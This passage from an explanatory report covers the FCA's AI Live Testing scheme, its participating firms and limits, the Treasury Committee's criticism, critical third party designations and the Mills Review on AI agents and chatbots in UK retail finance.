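3. **Testing and evaluation.** The firm runs the system in a live market and monitors it against the agreed risks and metrics. It then evaluates the findings jointly with the FCA and Advai.

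If the bank with the loan-arrears chatbot had joined, it should have identified poor results for vulnerable customers as a key risk during discovery. During validation, someone should have noticed that a random sample of 200 conversations was too small to measure that risk. The bank could then have sampled more conversations with vulnerable customers and, once live results showed the gap, sent those customers to trained staff within weeks.

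Live Testing covers the whole system, including human oversight and controls on inputs and outputs, but does not test foundation models on their own. In *AI Live Testing*, Ed Towers (2026), head of the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, explains that the FCA thinks a model's risks and benefits can only be understood in the context of a specific use. His argument makes sense for a chatbot whose risks depend heavily on its instructions and its customers. But if several banks use the same model, each may have to discover the same flaw for itself. Retail Banker International (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in April that the government wanted a shared set of tests for the general-purpose AI that UK lenders use.

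Advai sees everything that firms give the FCA, including their applications. Its staff sign confidentiality agreements and work on FCA laptops.

A test lasts about six months, depending on how long it takes to gather enough monitoring data. The firm doesn't get a certificate at the end. *AI Live Testing*, a 2025 FCA article by Towers and Mueller, says that approving or certifying models is outside the FCA's remit. The firm decides whether to keep, expand or withdraw the system, and remains responsible for monitoring it. The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time, for example because the project has stalled or the use has changed substantially. That would not in itself force the firm to withdraw the product. The FCA would have to use its ordinary powers to require a withdrawal.

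### Waivers, enforcement and liability

Participants get no automatic exemption from any rule, but the FCA may consider giving them individual guidance, a waiver or a modified requirement. By law, it can waive one of its own rules only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or wouldn't achieve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver wouldn't undermine the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive data protection or equality law. The FCA didn't mention a waiver in either of its announcements of the participating firms.

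Participants also get no protection from enforcement. Towers and Mueller stressed that Live Testing "isn't an enforcement or supervisory function", but nothing in the terms stops the FCA from acting on a breach it discovers during a test. The original Regulatory Sandbox offered more protection on paper. Its tools included "no enforcement action letters", in which the FCA could promise not to discipline a firm over a test if the firm was open, kept to the agreed limits and treated customers fairly.

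Taking part could help a firm in a later investigation. A senior manager who got expert advice, acted on it and kept the results would have good evidence of reasonable steps. The same records would count against a manager who saw a problem and did nothing about it. A firm couldn't avoid disclosing a serious fault by staying out of the scheme, because the FCA's Principles for Businesses already require firms to be open with their regulators.

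If a test harms a customer, the firm is responsible in the same way as for any other product. The terms don't transfer liability to the FCA or Advai, and the FCA expects participants to have a plan for addressing potential harm. The customer can complain in the usual way and may be able to sue the firm. Suing the FCA would be much harder, since it has statutory immunity from most claims for damages. The terms don't require firms to tell customers they are part of a test, although data protection law or the Consumer Duty may require some explanation of how firms use AI.

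### The two cohorts

The first firms joined in October 2025, and the FCA named them in December. The FCA (2026) announced the second group the following April.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
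| Uses | Debt resolution, financial advice, customer engagement, complaints handling, help with spending and saving | Targeted support for investments, credit score insights, agentic payments, detecting money laundering, identity checks on customers |

Scottish Widows, the pensions and insurance arm of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both cohorts, so 14 firms have filled the 15 places. The announcements don't specify which firm is testing which use.

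The first cohort focused on helping retail customers. The second also covers financial crime and "agentic payments", in which an AI agent makes a payment or helps to make one. Few firms in the 2026 survey were using AI agents for payments or planning to, so the second cohort gives the FCA an early look at this use.

The FCA appears not to have announced a third cohort by early December 2026. The terms provided for two cohorts, and a decision on making the service permanent was to follow the evaluation. In July, however, the Mills Review advised enlarging the Lab. The second cohort is due to finish testing by the end of the year.

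The FCA first planned to publish its evaluation in spring 2026. In January it moved the date to the end of the year, saying that testing and evaluating a model can take months. It now expects to publish in the first quarter of 2027. The October paper on good practice drew on Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, but the FCA has not yet published an evaluation of how the individual systems performed.

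### What the tests can and can't establish

Fifteen places are too few to show that AI is safe across UK finance. Suppose that one in 20 AI systems had a serious hidden fault, that the 15 places went to independent systems drawn at random, and that testing always found the fault. There would still be about a 46% chance of finding no faulty system (0.95 to the power of 15).

In practice, the selection is far from random. Firms volunteered knowing that the FCA would examine their systems closely, and the FCA admitted only those that had already done some testing and thought about governance. Careless firms are unlikely to apply or be admitted, so good results would be weak evidence about the firms that worry the FCA most.

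Six months is also a short time to test some products. A customer may notice a chatbot's wrong answer the same day, but a borrower with an unaffordable loan may not default for a year or more. The FCA's lending example includes default rates in economic upturns and downturns, which a six-month test could not cover.

The scheme is better suited to finding problems. If one firm's chatbot fails in an unexpected way, the FCA can warn every firm about it, even if that firm is unrepresentative. Towers says that firms in Live Testing tell the FCA where they struggle to interpret the rules, and that this gives it information about key risks in practice. This benefit is plausible, because without the scheme the FCA might first learn about some of these systems from complaints.

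Tests can also inform rules. Firms planning to issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, recently tried out proposed requirements in the FCA's older sandbox, and the FCA says this provided evidence for its policy. The FCA has not proposed any AI rules that firms could try out in Live Testing, but it could still use the scheme to find out what, for example, a requirement to log model versions would cost a bank.

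The FCA's dual role is a more awkward problem, because it both promotes these products and polices them. Parliament has given it a secondary objective of supporting growth and international competitiveness, and Live Testing applicants must show that their system could contribute to UK growth. When the FCA announced the scheme, Jessica Rusu said the regulator had committed to being "increasingly tech positive" (FCA, 2025). FCA staff choose the firms, help them design their tests and then evaluate the scheme, so they may find it hard to describe a project as a failure.

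Advai has a commercial interest because it sells AI testing while helping the FCA work out what good practice looks like. It also responded to the consultation on Live Testing, and its chief technology officer speaks in the FCA's *AI Lab Video* from the Sprint. None of this is improper, and the FCA needed a partner that understood the subject. But the evaluation would be more convincing if someone outside both organisations carried it out.

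Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the original UK sandbox in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), an independent working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. They found that firms entering the sandbox went on to raise about 15% more capital than firms that did not enter. They attributed this partly to investors having better information and partly to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty. But the paper did not measure whether customers got better products. The result is also of little relevance to Barclays or NatWest, which have little need of a sandbox to attract investors.

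The FCA could learn more by comparing its participants with the 45 unsuccessful applicants from the first round, to see whether the participants launched sooner and their customers had fewer problems. The measures suggested in the 2025 proposal include the number of firms that successfully tested models and "evidence of positive outcomes for consumers and markets", but not harm to customers or the number of systems that firms withdrew.

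## The dispute over AI agents, chatbots and shared suppliers

AI Live Testing covers only a handful of firms that asked to join, and the FCA relies on its ordinary rules for everyone else. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the MPs on the Treasury Committee concluded that this was not enough. According to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, they accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

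Most of the Committee's evidence concerned risks that witnesses foresaw, not losses AI had already caused. Lenders and insurers might make decisions nobody could explain, or tailor products so finely that some people couldn't get any. Chatbots might give bad financial advice. Trading systems might all react to a shock in the same way. The worry about shared suppliers was less hypothetical, because an outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 had disrupted British banks and the tax office.

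Jessica Rusu of the FCA had told the MPs that the current regime had "enough regulatory bite that we don't need to write new rules for AI". They didn't accept this, as City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* reported, and made three main recommendations:

- The FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a firm answers for harm.
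- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specifically about AI.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would put them under the financial regulators' oversight.

### The replies, and what followed

*Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that all three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label. The Treasury argued that existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of technology. The FCA said it had deliberately "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because AI was changing so fast, but it agreed to share examples of good practice.

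The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden gave the fullest defence. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles for managing risk in banks' models, and to two AI cyber-attack scenarios that an industry taskforce had written for firms to test themselves against. She also cited the Financial Policy Committee's judgement that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk, though the risks could grow quickly. Much of the rest of her list was surveys, roundtables and close monitoring, which the MPs could fairly call waiting.

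Meg Hillier, the Committee's chair, was less critical of the Bank than of the Treasury. She said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", but she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" over critical third parties.

The FCA's October paper met the Committee's deadline for guidance, but it is a collection of examples, a modest response to a request for comprehensive guidance. The Bank has made only partial progress on stress tests. Breeden agreed that they were useful and described three pieces of work: scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and simulations of whether AI trading agents would herd, buying or selling together and so making a shock worse. All three could feed into a stress test, in which firms would work out whether they could withstand a specified shock. No AI-specific stress test appears to have taken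 place by early December.

The Treasury designated the European or UK subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties with effect from 13 July 2026, about 18 months after the regime began on 1 January 2025. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) explains that more designations may follow.

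### What designation covers

The Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee critical third parties. They can demand information from these suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. The suppliers must comply with six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. The rules resemble the FCA's high-level principles for firms and include acting with integrity and being open with the regulators.

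The oversight covers only the "systemic" services a supplier provides to UK finance. The FCA's *Critical third parties* states that banks using those services remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

The Committee had asked for "the major AI and cloud providers" to be designated, but the Treasury has designated four cloud providers and no specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Many firms reach AI models through those four providers, so the regulators may end up overseeing some AI services anyway, if they treat those services as systemic. Breeden confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider whose failure threatened financial stability. The EU has designated more providers under its own resilience law, with 19 designations by the time Katten published *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

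A harder problem is that the legal test for designation concerns the failure or disruption of a service. If a model stays online but gives 20 banks the same bad answer, no service has obviously been disrupted. The regime is therefore well suited to dealing with another Amazon outage, but much less suited to dealing with an error that many banks share.

### The Mills Review

The FCA Board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to look further ahead. He drew on 140 written submissions, a consumer survey and discussions with regulators abroad. The result, published on 6 July, was Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*. He expects four shifts in retail finance by 2030:

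- Firms use AI in almost every function, with staff increasingly supervising it instead of doing the work.
- Customers delegate more of their finances to AI agents.
- Power moves towards whoever controls the AI through which customers search for and buy products.
- Fraud and cyber attacks become faster and cheaper, as do the defences.

Mills also sees large benefits. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and some £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. An agent that moved savings to a better rate could earn noticeably more interest for people who never get round to switching.

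He made seven recommendations, listed in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). In plainer words, the FCA should:

1. review the regulatory perimeter, starting with general-purpose chatbots;
2. co-ordinate better with other authorities on risks that cross the whole system;
3. monitor the move to autonomous AI and adapt its frameworks;
4. enlarge the AI Lab;
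5. help to build the foundations for finance run through agents, such as ways to identify an agent and prove its authority;
6. use AI agents in its own supervision;
7. develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage their money.

Mills found the overall framework sound. He says no firm argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime's accountability model, although many were working out how to comply with it as they automated more. This finding deserves some caution because Mills, as he says himself, helped to build the Consumer Duty, and regulated firms seldom ask for stricter personal liability.

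#### When nobody approves each action

Mills describes five roles for a person working with AI. An *operator* uses it as a tool, and a *collaborator* plans and acts alongside it. A *consultant*, despite the name, gets recommendations from the AI and then decides. An *approver* authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An *observer* only monitors results while the AI acts within agreed limits. Mills thinks the present rules work well for the first three roles but less well for the last two.

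Suppose a customer lets an agent move her savings to the best available rate. It makes hundreds of transfers without asking her, and one locks up her house deposit a month before she buys. She consented a year ago, in general terms. Her bank carried out a valid instruction, the agent stayed within its limits, and the model's developer did not know she existed. Mills notes that existing payment frameworks assume human approval, that one-off consent may not be enough for continuous action, and that customers may suffer losses before they notice. In his foreword he writes that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework".

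#### When many firms use the same model

An invented example illustrates his other reason for expecting strain. Ten lenders each have their own credit model, and each model has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing self-employed applicants. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten refuse them is about one in ten trillion, and someone refused by one lender can try another. If all ten rent the same model, each lender still faces a 5% risk, but there is also a 5% chance that self-employed people can't borrow from any of the ten.

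Real models are never fully independent, since developers train them on similar data. But the example shows why a supervisor who inspects the lenders one at a time could find no difference between the two cases. Mills argues that the FCA needs to map shared dependencies and test how systems behave together. He also suggests that millions of customers' agents, all seeking the best rate, could move savings so often that banks would have to change how they price accounts. He presents this as theoretical, which seems right for now because few firms in the 2026 survey had agents acting with little human involvement.

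### Chatbots and the perimeter

The perimeter covers specified activities that a company carries on by way of business. On the FCA's reading, a general-purpose chatbot that discusses investments falls outside its remit, but a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). That line may be less firm than it seems. Mills wants the FCA's review to bring in lawyers to examine how the "by way of business" test, the definition of advice and the rules on financial promotions apply to a conversation with a chatbot.

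The regulatory boundary can leave people with less protection when they receive more personal suggestions. Under a recent reform called targeted support, an authorised firm can suggest pension or investment options designed for a group of people with similar characteristics. To recommend something based on one customer's full circumstances, it generally has to meet the stricter rules for regulated advice. A general-purpose chatbot, however, can suggest a particular fund based on the same customer's salary, debts and plans. If the authorised firm gets it wrong, the customer can usually go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The chatbot user might have a claim under general consumer law, but could not take it to the ombudsman.

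Firms told Mills that this was unfair competition. It would become more unfair if chatbot companies started to earn referral fees or sell prominent places in their answers, and he expects the FCA to watch for both.

#### What consumers believe

Many people don't know where the regulatory boundary is. On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Roughly four in five of those with less investing experience had turned to AI for help. Among the younger respondents, 44% wrongly thought that financial information from AI was regulated. The 44% figure comes from only part of a small sample, and the survey didn't cover people over 40 or people with no interest in investing.

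In April, a larger survey by Yonder Consulting for the Mills Review questioned 5,026 retail financial services consumers. Only 40% correctly identified that there was no formal route for recourse in a scenario where a general-purpose AI tool advised on investment options. Some of the other 60% may not have known whether they were protected, rather than believing that they were. But people who don't know can't take their lack of protection into account when they decide how far to trust an answer.

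One in five of these consumers also thought they were likely or certain to use an AI tool that acted on its own within preset limits. International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* puts this at 11 million UK adults. The question was about a hypothetical product, and people often express more interest in those than they later show in real ones.

### Requests and duties

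The FCA gave much of its response to Mills on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech at a Bloomberg event (Rusu, 2026). According to EconoTimes, Rusu said the FCA was taking six of the seven recommendations into its current work. The article doesn't identify the seventh or explain what became of it. It may well be the public-interest money service, because the FCA already has some work under way that matches each of the others, and someone would have to build and pay for a new consumer service.

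Rusu asked providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice. She also said the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and leading AI developers on a framework for agents that act for customers. The framework would cover how to identify an agent, what authority the customer has delegated, who is accountable, and how the agent carries out a transaction. She said major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses. The FCA set no deadline for the disclaimers or the framework.

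These announcements sit alongside real legal duties, and the two are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Who it concerns | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | Authorised firms and their managers | Binding |
| Critical third party rules | Four cloud suppliers | Binding, for their systemic services |
| October examples of good practice | Authorised firms | No new requirements |
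| Reporting of AI failures and near misses | Authorised firms | Existing reporting rules bind; a speech can't extend them |
| Disclaimers on financial answers | General-purpose AI providers | A request |
| Framework for agents | Firms and AI developers | Planned |
| November page on agentic AI | Firms, technology providers, social media platforms | Expectations, enforceable only where a rule already applies |

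A chatbot company that ignores Rusu's request therefore breaks no FCA rule, and the FCA page of 24 November does not bind such a company either. One restriction does bind technology companies, however. Nobody may, in the course of business, invite or induce people to invest unless they are authorised, an authorised firm has approved the message, or an exemption applies. If a broker paid a chatbot company to steer users towards the broker's accounts, the chatbot company could be committing an offence.

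Disclaimers might correct the mistaken beliefs found in the surveys, if people read the disclaimers, but they would not give anyone a right to compensation. The government also plans to bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act, a plan the FCA welcomed in its April reply, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The Act mainly deals with illegal content and children's safety, so it would probably do little about a lawful but unsuitable pension suggestion.

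### AI agents inside the FCA

Mills thinks the FCA will need its own AI to supervise firms that use AI heavily. In what he calls an Agentic Supervisory Model, AI would run continuously across the FCA's work, looking for warning signs in individual firms and patterns across many. It would flag and rank these for staff. Human supervisors would still challenge firms and decide when to intervene, and the FCA would have to meet the standards of explainability and oversight it expects from others.

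The idea fits Rathi's (2026) call in June, in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, for more awareness of system-wide risk. It is the most direct answer to the ten-lenders problem, because software that compared refusals across all ten could spot what no single lender would. But it depends on firms supplying timely data in a consistent form. The FCA would also need to choose its models carefully, because monitoring agents that ran on the same model as the lenders' systems might miss the same problems.

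### New powers or the present ones

The best argument for new powers starts from the gaps in the present rules. The FCA can fine a bank whose chatbot misleads a borrower, but it can only ask a general-purpose provider for a disclaimer, even though the provider may be answering far more people's questions about money. A bank that rents a faulty model can switch it off, but it can't protect customers from nine other banks that keep using it. Waiting for clear evidence of harm is also risky, because new powers arrive slowly. If a new power took as long as the critical third parties regime, the FCA could be three or four generations of models behind by the time it first used that power.

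Mills himself sees a case for asking. Although Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI* finds no sign in his work that the FCA wants to write new rules, he recommends that it consider requesting stronger powers in three areas:

- the critical third parties regime, which is currently restricted to systemic issues;
- the Designated Activities Regime, through which the Treasury can put a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation;
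- the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, under which the competition authority can act directly against companies that break consumer law.

These positions are compatible. Mills is content with the rules for authorised firms and worried about companies that the rules don't reach.

Defenders of the present approach can argue that the feared harms have mostly not appeared. The Financial Policy Committee saw no systemic risk from firms' use of advanced AI in April, and few firms had highly autonomous agents by the autumn. Matthew Connell of the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for advisers, argued in CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee's report on AI in financial services* that good governance could address the risks without AI-specific regulation. Regulating chatbots could also backfire. If answering a question about pensions required a licence, some providers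 would probably block such questions, and people who can't afford an adviser might turn to strangers on social media. The authorities also haven't exhausted their existing powers. The Treasury could already designate an AI developer that met the test, and the competition authority can pursue a chatbot company that misleads consumers.

The defence is persuasive for authorised firms, where somebody is already responsible for the outcome, but weaker for general-purpose chatbots. A power to require a disclaimer, or to make a provider hand over data about financial questions, would go out of date more slowly than rules about how a model works. The risk that providers would stop answering financial questions is a good reason to choose such limited duties over full authorisation, but a weak reason to rely on voluntary requests.

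Mills asked the FCA to finish its perimeter review within three to six months, so by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The FCA appears not to have published any conclusions by early December. It can clarify its guidance on its own, but only the Treasury can change the perimeter.
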